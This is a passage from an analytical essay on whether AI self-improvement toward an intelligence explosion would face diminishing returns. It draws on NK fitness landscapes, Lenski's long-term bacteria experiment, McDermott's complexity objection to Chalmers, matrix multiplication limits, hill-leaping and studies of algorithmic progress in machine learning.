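Even this climb slows down. With 20 parts, about ten of them wrong, a designer who changes parts at random needs two tries on average to find the first improvement. The last improvement takes about twenty, because only one part is still wrong. The climb slows partly because the designer doesn't know that the parts are independent. A designer who knew this could test each part once and finish in 20 tests.

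At the other extreme, K is N − 1 and every part depends on all the others. Changing one part then replaces all N contributions with new random numbers, so you can't predict a design's height from its neighbours' heights. Kauffman and Levin (1987) had already analysed such landscapes in *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes*. A design is a local maximum if it is higher than all N of its neighbours. Since the heights are random, each of these N + 1 designs is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance that a given design is a local maximum is 1/(N + 1). With 2<sup>N</sup> designs, the expected number of local maxima is 2<sup>N</sup>/(N + 1). For 20 parts, that is about 50,000 peaks among roughly a million designs.

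### How short a climb can be

Kauffman and Levin also estimated how many steps a climb takes on this roughest landscape. A climb that starts from the worst design moves to the first better neighbour it finds. That neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ranking, so on average it is better than half of all designs. Each later step covers, on average, half the remaining distance to the top of the ranking, so the share of neighbours that are better than the current design halves at every step.

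With 1,000 neighbours, about 500 are still better after the first step, then 250, 125 and so on. After about ten steps, on average only one better neighbour is left, and the climb is likely to stop. The expected number of tests needed to find an improvement doubles with each step, from one for the first to about 500 for the tenth.

In general, the number of steps is at most about the base-2 logarithm of the number of neighbours, so having many more neighbours hardly lengthens the climb. In Kauffman and Levin's example, a chain of 10 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, has 190 neighbours and a chain of 100 has 1,900, but the limit rises only from seven or eight steps to eleven.

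A more careful climber might test every neighbour and move to the best one. On a fully random landscape this makes the climb even shorter, averaging less than two steps. The first step already reaches the region where most climbs end, but the climber has to test all the neighbours before taking it.

The mountain a climber can reach also depends on the starting point. For chains of 64 amino acids, Kauffman and Levin calculated that a climb from the worst design could end on at most about 10<sup>15</sup> of the landscape's roughly 10<sup>80</sup> peaks. A climb from any given start therefore cannot reach most of the good designs on such a landscape.

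Climbing a fully random landscape is the same as the random search described earlier, with a limited number of tests. Real design landscapes are rarely this random. A small change to a good engine usually produces another fairly good engine, which is why engineers make small changes.

### Between the two extremes

Most real landscapes probably lie between K = 0 and K = N − 1. To study these, Kauffman and Weinberger simulated climbs from random starting points on 100 landscapes for each combination of N and K. The table gives the average results for designs with 96 parts.

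| Other parts that affect each part (K) | Steps before the climb stops | Height reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.8 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 46.9 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 34.7 | 0.71 |
| 24 | 16.0 | 0.66 |
| 48 | 9.3 | 0.62 |
| 95 | 5.1 | 0.58 |

Random designs have an average height of 0.5, so a climb on the roughest landscape gains only about half as much as one on the smoothest. Kauffman and Weinberger attribute this to conflicting constraints. When each part affects many others, a change that improves one contribution usually lowers several others.

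A few interactions help, though. With K at 0, there is only one peak and every climb reaches it, but its height is only about two thirds, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With K at 2, each part has eight possible contributions instead of two, so better combinations exist, and the climbs still get close enough to the best ones to end higher than they do with K at 0.

Kauffman and Weinberger tried to estimate K for a real case, the improvement of antibodies during an infection. The immune system starts with antibodies that roughly fit the invader, and mutation and selection then improve the fit in about six to eight steps. Climbs in the model were this short when K was about 40. But Kauffman and Levin had already found that a fully random landscape, where the limit was about ten steps, also matched the observation well. If two such different landscapes fit the data, we can't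 infer much from the number of steps about how rugged the real one is. Kauffman and Weinberger also acknowledged that nobody knew whether mature antibodies are at local maxima.

### Bacteria that keep improving

The longest direct test of hill-climbing is an experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) describes the procedure. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into a flask of fresh liquid, where a small amount of glucose limits how much the bacteria can grow. The bacteria then multiply a hundredfold, over about 6.6 generations, before the next transfer. The conditions never change, so any improvement comes from the bacteria themselves.

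Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze a sample of each population. The frozen bacteria survive, so the researchers can later thaw them and have them compete with their descendants in the same flask. Fitness in this experiment is the descendants' growth rate divided by their ancestors', so a fitness of 1.5 means the descendants grow 50% faster.

According to *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, an essay on the experiment, the first 2,000 generations or so brought large gains in distinct steps, and progress then slowed substantially. The slowdown could mean the bacteria were nearing a peak. In 2013, Michael Wiser and colleagues tested that explanation by fitting two curves to the results from the first 50,000 generations. On one curve, fitness approaches a ceiling of about 1.70. The other is a power law, on which fitness keeps rising forever but more and more slowly. Both fit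 well, but the power law fit much better. When fitted to only the first 20,000 generations, the curve with a ceiling consistently underestimated later improvement, while the power law predicted it accurately.

Lenski and colleagues then checked the predictions against another 10,000 generations. They ran more than 1,100 new competitions with samples from nine populations, leaving out three they could not test reliably by the usual method. All nine had continued to improve.

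| Generations | Predicted by the curve with a ceiling | Predicted by the power law | Observed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| Both together | 1.3% | 3.9% | 5.1% |

This is strong evidence against the ceiling that Wiser's team fitted, but it cannot rule out a higher one, since two curves that differ only in the distant future would look alike after 60,000 generations. It also shows that a climb can continue for a very long time after its gains have become small.

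Progress without a ceiling can still be extremely slow. Under the power law, each doubling of the number of generations increases fitness by about 7%. The bacteria would need about 286,000 generations, or nearly 120 years, to become twice as fit as their ancestors, and more than 8,000 years to become three times as fit. If we treat each generation as a unit of research effort, the returns to effort, r, are only about 0.1. That figure doesn't carry over to AI research, which doesn't rely on blind mutation.

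The model that Wiser and colleagues built to explain the power law includes two causes of the slowdown. First, a helpful mutation tends to give a smaller advantage to bacteria that are already fitter. Second, because these bacteria don't exchange genes through sex, two helpful mutations that arise in different cells compete, and one is often lost. An engineering team could avoid the second problem by combining both improvements in one design, unless they interfere with each other. Several populations evolved much higher mutation rates, which sped up their search, and their fitness rose faster than that of the others, as the model predicted.

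However, we can't tell from the shape of the curve what kind of landscape the bacteria are climbing. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014), which analyses the same experiment, finds that slowing gains alone barely distinguish between explanations, including some in which mutations don't interact at all. In the NK model, too, climbs slow down even when K is 0.

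Shorter experiments are even less informative. *Power law fitness landscapes and their ability to predict fitness* compares several models with data from yeast that evolved for about 500 generations. A power law was again the most probable model, but the data did not rule out any of the others, and in two datasets a curve that levels off fit almost as well. After a few years of slowing progress in AI, we would be similarly unsure whether it was going to level off.

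### Whether every method has a limit

McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limits, and Chalmers answered by asking for only a small extension. McDermott (2012) also makes the objection mathematically, claiming in *Theorem (informal statement)* that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP.

P is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, though nobody has proved it. If they do, some solutions are easy to check but hard to find. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all the rest. One example is deciding whether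 a salesman can visit every city on a list and return home without travelling more than a given distance.

McDermott formally defines an extendible method as one that produces a series of programs. Each program must solve, in polynomial time, every problem up to a certain size in an NP-complete class, and that size grows from one program to the next. If the method also produces the programs quickly, anyone with a large problem could extend it until it produced a program that handles problems of that size, then run that program. This would solve NP-complete problems quickly, so P would equal NP. If P and NP differ, no such method exists.

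Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon accepted that P and NP probably differ but replied that McDermott had formalized the wrong notion. An intelligence explosion requires programs that vastly outperform humans, and humans can't solve every large NP-complete problem quickly either. According to Muehlhauser, McDermott agreed. The exchange is harder to follow because the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* mistakenly printed a faulty draft of McDermott's *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers* (2012). McDermott put a corrected version on his website.

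The travelling salesman problem shows why this reply is convincing. Kauffman and Levin treat the problem as a landscape in which two routes are neighbours if swapping two cities turns one into the other, so each route through 100 cities has 4,950 neighbours. If P and NP differ, no fast method can find the shortest route for every possible set of cities. But computers routinely find very good routes by making small changes to worse ones, and a delivery company gains little from knowing that its route is the best possible.

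McDermott's theorem therefore doesn't show that improvement must stop near the human level. It also doesn't show how far any actual method can be extended. People usually discover that only by trying, though in a few cases mathematicians have proved where a method must stop.

### A method with a proved limit

One of these cases is matrix multiplication, where a matrix is a table of numbers. The method taught in school takes about n<sup>3</sup> multiplications for two tables with n rows and n columns. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n<sup>2.81</sup>, and others have lowered the exponent since. It cannot go below 2, because the answer alone contains n<sup>2</sup> numbers.

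Strassen introduced the laser method in 1986. It starts from a small algebraic formula that performs several overlapping calculations in few arithmetic operations. Mathematicians combine many copies of the formula, then remove terms until only separate, ordinary matrix multiplications remain. The more of these are left for the same number of operations, the lower the exponent.

Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd soon found a very good starting formula. They brought the exponent down to 2.3755 by treating two copies of it as a single unit. The obvious way to extend the method was to use larger units, with four, eight or more copies. The analysis became much more laborious, and the next improvement took about twenty years. François Le Gall published these results for units of up to 32 copies in 2014:

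| Copies in each unit | Exponent | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3871900 | – |
| 2 | 2.3754770 | 0.0117130 |
| 4 | 2.3729269 | 0.0025501 |
| 8 | 2.3728642 | 0.0000627 |
| 16 | 2.3728640 | 0.0000002 |
| 32 | 2.3728639 | 0.0000001 |

These gains shrink even faster than those in the halving series. In the same year, Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and Le Gall proved that the approach itself limited the gains. Even with units of unlimited size, it could never reach an exponent of 2.3725, and a wide class of variations on it could never reach 2.3078.

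In 2022, Ran Duan, Hongxun Wu and Renfei Zhou got below the first of these limits, with an exponent of about 2.3719. The proof still held, because it covered only the exact approach Le Gall used. They noticed that the standard analysis wasted some of the terms it removed, and changed the procedure to keep more of them. By 2024, further work along these lines had lowered the exponent to about 2.3713, still well above 2.3078.

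This history supports McDermott's point that methods run out, but it also shows that a method's limit depends on how narrowly one defines the method. A small change in the analysis passed a limit that no amount of extra calculation could have passed. But the new gains were small. The exponent fell by about 0.43 between 1969 and the late 1980s, while mathematicians were introducing several new methods, and by only about 0.004 in the following decades, while they refined one of them.

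These matrix multiplication algorithms are faster only for matrices far too large for any computer, so they don't speed up the training of neural networks, even though training consists largely of multiplying matrices. They are useful here because they show how one method approached its limit, which is rarely so easy to measure.

### Whether many dimensions prevent a designer from getting stuck

Chalmers considered whether hill-climbing from the human mind might end at a local maximum. He thought this less likely because intelligence space has an enormous number of dimensions and possible paths. He did not develop the argument, but it has considerable merit.

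A hiker who can walk only east or west may reach a point where the ground falls away on both sides. If the hiker could also walk north or south, that point might be a mountain pass with higher ground to the north. Each added dimension is another possible way up, and a point is a local maximum only if the ground falls in every direction. One of Lenski's populations gained a new way up when, after many thousands of generations, it evolved the ability to feed on the citrate that was in the flasks along with the glucose. None of the other populations could do this.

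Research on neural networks supports the same idea. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce its errors. This is like hill-climbing, except that the goal is a low point instead of a high one. Researchers used to worry that training would get stuck in a local minimum, where every small adjustment increases the errors. In 2014, Yann Dauphin, Razvan Pascanu and colleagues argued that in high dimensions the more common obstacle is a saddle point, which is flat like a mountain pass but has a way down. If each direction were equally likely to lead up or down, a flat point with 20 directions would have about a one in a million chance of being a local minimum, and networks have far more than 20 weights. In experiments with small networks, they found that flat points with larger errors also had more directions leading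 down, so the local minima where training could get stuck mostly had small errors.

Kauffman and Levin's formula gives a similar result for the fully random landscape. If a design is better than a fraction x of all designs, the chance that it is better than all N of its neighbours is x<sup>N</sup>. The table shows this chance for designs with 20 and with 200 parts.

| The design is better than | Chance of a local maximum with 20 parts | With 200 parts |
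|---|---|---|
| 50% of all designs | 1 in a million | Practically zero |
| 95% | 36% | 1 in 28,000 |
| 99.5% | 90% | 37% |

A climb with more dimensions is therefore much less likely to stop at a mediocre design and tends to end at a higher rank. Chalmers is right to this extent, even on the least favourable landscape.

Adding parts to a design creates more peaks, but the number of possible designs grows much faster. In Kauffman and Weinberger's simulations, doubling the number of parts from 8 to 16 raised the number of possible designs from 256 to 65,536. With K at 2, the number of peaks rose from 5 to 26, but their share of all designs fell from 2% to 0.04%. When every part affected every other, the number of peaks rose from 34 to 4,370, and their share fell from 13% to 7%. A climber would therefore meet a peak less often on both landscapes, which matters more to it than the total number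 of peaks.

A more serious objection is that the peaks that climbs reach can get lower as designs gain parts. When every part affected every other, Kauffman and Weinberger's climbs reached an average height of 0.66 with 8 parts but only 0.58 with 96, a decline they call a complexity catastrophe. It happens because the height is the average of one random number per part, and averages of many numbers cluster closely around 0.5. A climb on a larger landscape ends at a higher rank among all designs, but the designs at that rank are barely better than ordinary ones. The highest peak stays at roughly 0.8, so good designs exist, but climbing almost never leads to them.

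Like many findings of diminishing returns, this one depends partly on the scale used to measure value. If we summed the parts' contributions instead of averaging them, the 96-part designs would be worth about ten times as much as the 8-part ones. The earlier table avoids this problem because all its designs have 96 parts. In that table, raising K from 2 to 95 lowered the height reached from 0.71 to 0.58.

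The number of interactions therefore matters more than the number of dimensions. In the simulations, the heights reached did not fall as designs grew larger, as long as K stayed small. *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* (2017) reports that with K fixed, the length of a climb grows in proportion to the number of parts, while the share of designs that are local maxima shrinks exponentially. Kauffman and Weinberger report that when K is 2, the highest peaks lie close together and can be reached from more starting points than the lower ones. Chalmers's argument works well on a landscape like this.

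AI systems probably have some parts of each kind. If engineers speed up the code for one operation on a chip without changing its output, nothing else has to change. But if they change a network's architecture, they may also have to change the training data, the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) and much of the surrounding code before they can tell whether the new architecture is better. Engineers often divide a system into modules to limit such interactions, which makes the system easier to improve in small steps. The division can become an obstacle, though, if a much better design requires different modules.

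The evidence from training neural networks is also less relevant to designing them. A training algorithm can calculate, in one operation, how a slight change to each of billions of weights would affect the errors. An engineer choosing between architectures cannot do this and may need a separate training run to test each change. If only one of a design's 1,000 neighbours is better, the design is not a local maximum, but finding that neighbour takes about 500 tests on average. Extra dimensions make an improvement more likely to exist but no easier to find. A designer may therefore run out of time or computing power long before reaching a local maximum.

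Climbers can also escape from a peak by sometimes going downhill, as *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics*, a review of such models, suggests. In the three-part example, a designer at 111 who accepted a fall from 0.70 to 0.63 could then reach the best design, at 0.83. But most downhill steps don't lead to a better design, and the designer can't tell in advance which ones will.

The alternative is to change several parts at once. On the fully random landscape with 20 parts, a designer who changes one part at a time has 20 neighbours to test and may get stuck on any of about 50,000 peaks. Allowing up to two changes at once leaves about 5,000 peaks but raises the number of neighbours to 210. With up to three changes at once, there are fewer than 800 peaks but 1,350 neighbours. If the designer can change all 20 parts at once, only the highest peak is left, but finding it by trial and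 error could mean testing all of the roughly one million designs.

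## Hill-leaping: reaching a distant design without the steps between

Changing every part at once frees a designer from local maxima, but this helps little if the only way to find a better design is to test millions at random. In the more selective process that Chalmers called hill-leaping, a designer "sees a favourable area of intelligence space some distance away" and leaps to it. How much hill-leaping can achieve depends largely on how well the designer can identify better designs that are far from the current one.

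### One answer to two problems

In 2010, Chalmers offered leaping as an answer to the worry that a climb from the human mind might get stuck at a local maximum. He had answered diminishing returns separately, in an earlier paragraph, using the proportionality thesis, the example of Turing and gains in speed. Two years later he applied leaping to diminishing returns as well. McDermott expected the gains to converge on a limit, and Chalmers replied that his original discussion of diminishing returns had covered this. He now counted leaping as part of that discussion, and wrote that it "can get us much further than mere hill-climbing".

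However, a local maximum is a different problem from diminishing returns, which concern a series of improvements rather than a single design. Either can occur without the other. Lenski's bacteria kept improving for 60,000 generations, so they were not stuck at a local maximum, but their gains became very small. Conversely, an engineer could make ten improvements of 10% each and then find that no small change helps.

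One good leap is enough to escape a local maximum. To overcome diminishing returns, designers have to keep making good leaps, and the leaps must not become much harder to find or much less valuable. Leaping doesn't help if the present hill is already the highest.

### Blind leaps

The simplest kind of leap is a large random change. Kauffman and Levin worked out how often such leaps succeed on rugged landscapes. They compared the problem to moving around in the Alps, where moving one metre hardly changes your altitude but moving 50 kilometres could leave you at almost any altitude. For long enough leaps, any rugged landscape therefore behaves like a fully random one, so the same rule for how often leaps succeed applies to all of them.

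On average, each successful leap halves the share of designs that are better than the current one, as each step of a climb does on a fully random landscape. The expected wait for the next success therefore doubles, so doubling the number of generations adds roughly one improvement. Testing more designs per generation gives a better result at the start but hardly changes the number of improvements.

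Kauffman and Levin tested the doubling rule on model networks of 50 or 100 genes that switch one another on and off, searching for a network that would settle into a chosen pattern. In each generation they copied the best network, randomly rewired half the connections in each copy, and kept the best result. The number of improvements closely followed the rule. In a second test, on travelling salesman routes through 100 cities, each doubling of the number of generations yielded roughly 0.8 improvements, where the rule predicts one. The rule is slightly too optimistic, because doubling the number of independent random tries adds only about 0.7 new records on average.

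The wait for the next successful leap more than doubles if the designer climbs between leaps. Suppose a blind leap lands on a design that only one in 1,000 others can beat. The next successful blind leap then takes about 1,000 tries. If the designer first climbs until only one design in 100,000 is better, the next successful leap takes about 100,000 tries.

Kauffman and Levin expected search to go through three stages as a result. At first, large random changes bring the quickest gains, because an average design is easy to beat. Small steps then become more productive. When those run out, progress stops until a rare leap lands on the side of a better hill and climbing can begin again. They thought bicycles had developed similarly. Soon after the first crude bicycle, it was easy to think of very different designs that were better, but radical improvements later became rare, and eventually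 even minor ones were difficult.

*Simulating short- and long-term evolutionary dynamics on rugged landscapes* (2021) describes a model of evolution in which genomes could change one site at a time or undergo an inversion, which reverses the order of a stretch of the genome. After a long wait, a helpful inversion would set off a burst of further improvements.

Moderate jumps can do better than very small or very large ones. In Kauffman and Levin's travelling salesman simulations, swapping one pair of cities at a time stopped producing improvements after about 60, while making two or three swaps at once kept producing them. Improvements came more slowly with four swaps, and more slowly still with completely random rearrangements, which discard what was good about the current route.

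### Fisher's geometric model

Large random changes seldom help, even on a landscape with a single smooth hill. The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher showed this in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930), using a model in which each independent feature of an organism is one dimension of a space. An organism is fitter the closer it is to the point that represents the best possible organism. A mutation moves the organism some distance in a random direction.

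The present organism lies on the surface of an imaginary sphere centered on the best point. A mutation helps if it ends inside the sphere. A tiny mutation has nearly an even chance of doing so, because at that scale the surface is almost flat. A larger one usually ends outside, and one longer than the sphere's diameter can never help. For a mutation of length r in n dimensions, with the best point at distance z, the chance of improvement is roughly the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds r√n/(2z).

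| Length of the change, compared with the distance to the best design | Chance that it helps with 100 features | With 10,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 31% |
| 10% | 31% | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 20% | 16% | Practically zero |
| 40% | 2% | Practically zero |
| 60% | 0.1% | Practically zero |

The odds also get worse as the design improves. With 100 features, a change whose length is 20% of the remaining distance to the best design helps 16% of the time. Once the designer has gone half that distance, a change of the same length is 40% of what remains and helps only 2% of the time.

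Large changes bring larger gains when they succeed. The geneticist Motoo Kimura later pointed out that populations often lose very small improvements by chance, so medium-sized mutations may contribute most to evolution. This makes the best mutation size somewhat larger, but that size still shrinks as the number of features grows.

Fisher's model limits how much the enormous number of dimensions in intelligence space can support Chalmers's argument. Extra dimensions help hill-climbing but hinder blind leaping, because a random change in 10,000 features almost certainly makes many of them worse. A designer who leaps across such a space therefore needs a good reason to choose a particular direction.

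### How far to search

Even a designer who can't see any particular hill can choose how far away to look. In *Optimal search on a technology landscape*, Kauffman, Lobo and Macready (2000) asked how this choice should depend on a company's present technology. Their model resembles the NK model, with height representing efficiency. The parts are the operations in a company's production method, each with a few possible settings, such as moving goods by conveyor belt or forklift.

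The patent application *Method for optimal search on a technology landscape* (2001) describes simulations of a company whose method has 100 operations, each with two settings. The company starts with an efficiency of about 0.35, 0.50 or 0.70, where an average method scores 0.50. For each starting efficiency, the simulations sampled 5,000 methods at every distance, from one changed operation to all 100, to find the best distance for a company that tested six methods and kept the most efficient.

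For an average company, the best search distance depended on how strongly its operations affected one another. It was about 50 changes with very few interactions, about five with five interactions per operation, and lower still with eleven. A company with a poor method did best by searching far from it, while one with a good method did best by staying very close.

This happens because distant methods are about average, no matter how good the present one is. In this model, the standard deviation of efficiency across random methods is only about 0.03. Half of all random methods are better than one with an efficiency of 0.50, but only about one in a trillion is better than one at 0.70. The company's search therefore has diminishing returns, even though the company can learn from its present position. The searcher in Kortum's model cannot, because that searcher draws every idea afresh.

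The leading AI systems come from decades of work and are presumably far better than a random arrangement of the same parts. Random leaps from them would be hopeless, so anyone who wants to leap needs information about where to land.

### Leaping with a rough map

Gavetti and Levinthal (2000), in *Looking forward and looking backward*, simulated organizations that had only a crude version of such information. The true landscape had many dimensions, but each organization's mental map had only a few. Each organization used its map to choose a promising region, then improved its position there by trial and error. Even a crude map was a powerful guide to where to begin, and it usefully narrowed the later search. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, organizations with maps came to dominate when the simulation included competition for survival.

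Even an incomplete map can help, as in the three-part landscape from the previous section. Suppose the designer knows only the average height of the four designs with a given part set to 0 and of the four with it set to 1. The designer chooses the setting with the higher average, starts at random from one of the four designs with that setting, and always moves to the best neighbour. The table shows how many of the possible starting points lead to the best design, which has a height of 0.83. The others lead to the lower peak, at 0.70.

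| What the map shows | Average height with 0 | Average height with 1 | Starts that lead to the best design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 5 of 8 |
| Part 3 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 4 of 4 |
| Part 1 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 3 of 4 |
| Part 2 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 2 of 4 |

A map of part 3 alone guarantees success, although it leaves out two thirds of the design. But a map of part 2 is worse than no map, even though both of its averages are correct, because the region with the slightly higher average is less likely to lead to the best design. So an incomplete map can be useful, but only if it includes features that matter.

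Experience with other problems can also guide a leap. Farjoun (2008) discusses a model by Gavetti, Levinthal and Jan Rivkin in which managers in a new industry look for its most relevant features, recall an industry that shared them, and copy the broad policies that worked there. The managers then search locally from those policies. The approach works particularly well if they correctly identify the features that distinguish their own industry. If they don't, they may leap to a solution for a different problem.

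Scientific theory can guide engineers to more distant designs than analogy can. Before anyone had flown a jet, engineers could calculate that propellers would lose efficiency at high speed and that a gas turbine might do better. They had no nearby designs to learn from, but the laws of physics applied to the new engine as well as the old one. Nobody has an equally good theory of intelligence, so AI researchers usually have to rely on analogies, partial theories and small experiments.

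### What a leap costs

Designers usually compare a new design with an old one that people have spent years improving. Suppose the old design scores 100. Ten very different designs all start at 80, and one would reach 150 after 20 rounds of tuning, while the others would never get past 90. A designer who tests each once will reject all ten. To find the good one, the designer has to keep tuning a worse design for a while without knowing whether it will surpass the old one. If one in ten new designs is good and each gets the full 20 rounds, finding a good one takes about 200 rounds on average. If the designer can recognize a bad one after five rounds, the average falls to about 65.

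This patience lets a designer accept a landing at the foot of a better hill, which Kauffman and Levin's blind leaper would reject as a step down. But if the designer picks hills at random and climbs each one, the number of hills they must climb to find a higher peak still roughly doubles after each success.

A small test can also favour the wrong design. Suppose an established design scores 50 in a small experiment and gains 10 points with each tenfold increase in computing power, while a new one starts at 40 but gains 15. The old design is better until the experiment is 100 times as large, where both score 70. Beyond that, the new one scores higher, but a company that compares them only at the smallest size won't see this. If the trends are steady, the company can predict the crossing by testing each design at two small sizes. If they aren't, it has to run a large test. The shortage of computing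 power for experiments is therefore an especially serious problem for leaping.

Maps also become less reliable away from known designs. Kauffman and colleagues measure this by the correlation between the efficiencies of two methods, which falls as the methods become less alike. If the correlation is 0.9 for methods that differ in one operation and falls by the same proportion with each further change, it is about 0.35 after ten changes and 0.005 after fifty. Data from existing designs are then almost useless for predicting the efficiency of a design fifty changes away, unless a theory connects the two.

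The more designs a company compares using unreliable predictions, the more likely it is that the most promising one will disappoint. Suppose a company's present design scores 100, and it predicts the scores of 1,000 distant designs. All of them would really score 80, but the predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 10. The highest prediction will be about 112, or about 129 if the company considers a million designs. In both cases the company would expect a gain, but leaping to the chosen design would lower its score from 100 to 80. So if AI systems can propose more designs than people can, they also need better ways to check them.

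Leaping can also waste know-how. In Gavetti and Levinthal's simulations, an organization could benefit from changing its map, since each new map directed attention to different features of the problem. But it could also lose tacit knowledge, the practical skill it had built up under the old map. According to AcaWiki, organizations that changed maps did much worse than those that kept one. AI systems may lose less know-how, because they can store detailed records and run the old approach alongside the new one, though tuning that suits one architecture may not suit another.

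### What it takes to outrun diminishing returns

Leaping overcomes diminishing returns only if new hills restore the gains often enough. Suppose the gains on each hill start at 10% and halve with each generation, so that one hill can raise capability to at most about 1.21 times its starting level. If the designers leap to a new hill every three generations, each hill multiplies capability by about 1.18. The gains still diminish on every hill, but capability grows a hundredfold in 82 generations, compared with 49 for a constant gain of 10%.

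This fails if the hills get smaller. Suppose the designers still leap every three generations, but each new hill offers only half the gains of the last, so the second offers 5%, 2.5% and 1.25%. Capability then never exceeds 1.41 times its starting level, however many times they leap.

It also fails, in practice, if the leaps become too rare. Suppose every hill is as good as the first, but the designers need three generations to find the second, six more to find the third, and so on, with the wait doubling each time, as with blind leaps. If they keep climbing while they wait, capability has no ceiling and doubles after 23 generations, but a hundredfold increase takes about 25 million generations.

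| Leaps | Capability after 49 generations | Generations for a hundredfold increase | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.21 | Never | 1.21 |
| Every three generations, to equally good hills | 16.4 | 82 | None |
| Every three generations, to hills half as good each time | 1.41 | Never | 1.41 |
| To equally good hills, but each wait is twice as long | 2.5 | About 25 million | None |

These examples assume that every generation does research at the same rate. If AI systems do the research, better systems can do it faster, which shortens the waits between hills. Let capability mean the amount of research a system can do in a given time. Progress then speeds up if each hill raises capability by a larger percentage than it raises the research needed for the next.

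In the last row, a full hill increases capability by 21%, while the research needed for the next one doubles. Each wait is therefore about 65% longer than the one before, and r, the returns to research effort, is about 0.28. If each hill tripled capability instead, r would be about 1.6, and each hill would take two thirds as long as the last, even though leaps kept getting harder to find. Good maps could have the same effect with smaller hills. If they limited the growth in required research to 10% per hill, gains of 21% would give an r of about 2.

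So leaping can have diminishing returns and still produce an explosion, as long as the leaps are large enough for the effort they take. The leaping also doesn't have to continue forever. If AI++ requires a hundredfold increase in capability, seven hills that each double it are enough.

Chalmers would probably add that more intelligent designers will have better maps. This is plausible, but it relies on the proportionality thesis again. A designer who is 21% better must see enough further to find the next hill with the resources available. Leaping is therefore one way the thesis could turn out to be true, at least for long enough to matter, rather than an answer to diminishing returns that would work even if the thesis were false.

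### Possible leaps and unreachable regions

Thorstad accepts that one or more sharp leaps could, in theory, lead quickly to superintelligence. But he argues that this possibility alone adds little to the case for an intelligence explosion, and that defenders of the idea need to say why such leaps are likely. He makes the point in a footnote about emergent abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as AI models get larger.

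A company can get a sudden gain in ability without a leap in design, by making the same kind of model slightly larger, and a completely new design may at first perform no better than the old one. But Thorstad's objection applies to both sudden gains and leaps in design. Chalmers described what a successful leap would be like but gave no evidence about how often designers can make one, how much they gain or how quickly the cost rises. The jet engine shows that large leaps happen, but people remember it because it worked. To estimate the returns, we would also have to count the failed leaps and what they cost.

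But the objection doesn't show that leaps are unlikely. A forecast that assumes only small steps also needs evidence, particularly in a field that has changed its methods before. Thorstad can reasonably reply that he is asking people who predict an explosion for evidence, and that a few leaps of unknown size don't provide it.

Chalmers conceded that some regions of intelligence space might be out of reach of both hill-climbing and hill-leaping. He tentatively compared them to the inaccessible cardinals of set theory, which are infinities too large to build from smaller ones by the usual methods.

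The comparison is stricter than it needs to be. If there are finitely many possible designs of a given size, a lucky guess could hit any of them, so none is strictly unreachable. But a design that takes a trillion random tests to find is out of reach in practice unless designers have some theory, analogy or experiment to guide them towards it.

Which designs are out of reach therefore depends on the designer. An AI system that understood learning better than people do might find designs that no human would think of testing. How much its greater intelligence helps depends on why people don't know where to leap. It should help a great deal if researchers already have the relevant evidence but can't work out what it implies. But if the evidence doesn't exist yet, even a very intelligent system may have to run slow and expensive experiments first.

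## Small steps and large jumps in the history of machine learning

Neither Chalmers nor Thorstad counted past leaps. Machine learning is a good place to look for them because it has improved quickly and researchers can rebuild old designs to compare with new ones.

Earlier studies of algorithms found steady progress. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) quotes a 2013 survey by Katja Grace of several decades of progress in chess, Go, physics simulation and mathematical optimization. Grace found that most improvements were incremental, "forming a relatively smooth curve on the scale of years". In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues found a similar trend in language models, estimating that the computing power needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of roughly 22,000-fold in a decade.

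However, the curve is smooth because Ho's team assumed exponential progress. They also tried dozens of statistical models, which gave a wide range of rates of progress, according to Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*.

### Taking the gains apart

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) instead trained small language models with and without particular innovations, then compared how much computing power each version needed to reach the same loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text.

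They began with components of the transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. They varied its activation function, normalization, way of encoding word order, learning-rate schedule and optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights). Most of these changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The separate gains, including the gain from adopting the transformer itself, multiply to 21.7-fold, but all the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold improvement. As with Lenski's bacteria, an improvement helped less when the design was already good.

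The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, replaced recurrent networks such as the LSTM. An LSTM reads text one word at a time and carries a running memory, while a transformer compares all the words in a passage directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes, up to 29 million weights for the transformer. Each tenfold increase in computing power reduced the transformer's avoidable loss by about 19% and the LSTM's by 14%, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach an easy performance target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating from these results gives a ratio of about 77 at the scale of 2017 and 352 at the scale of 2023.

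By contrast, when the team undid four of the later components, the resulting "retro" transformer improved with scale almost exactly as fast as the modern one.

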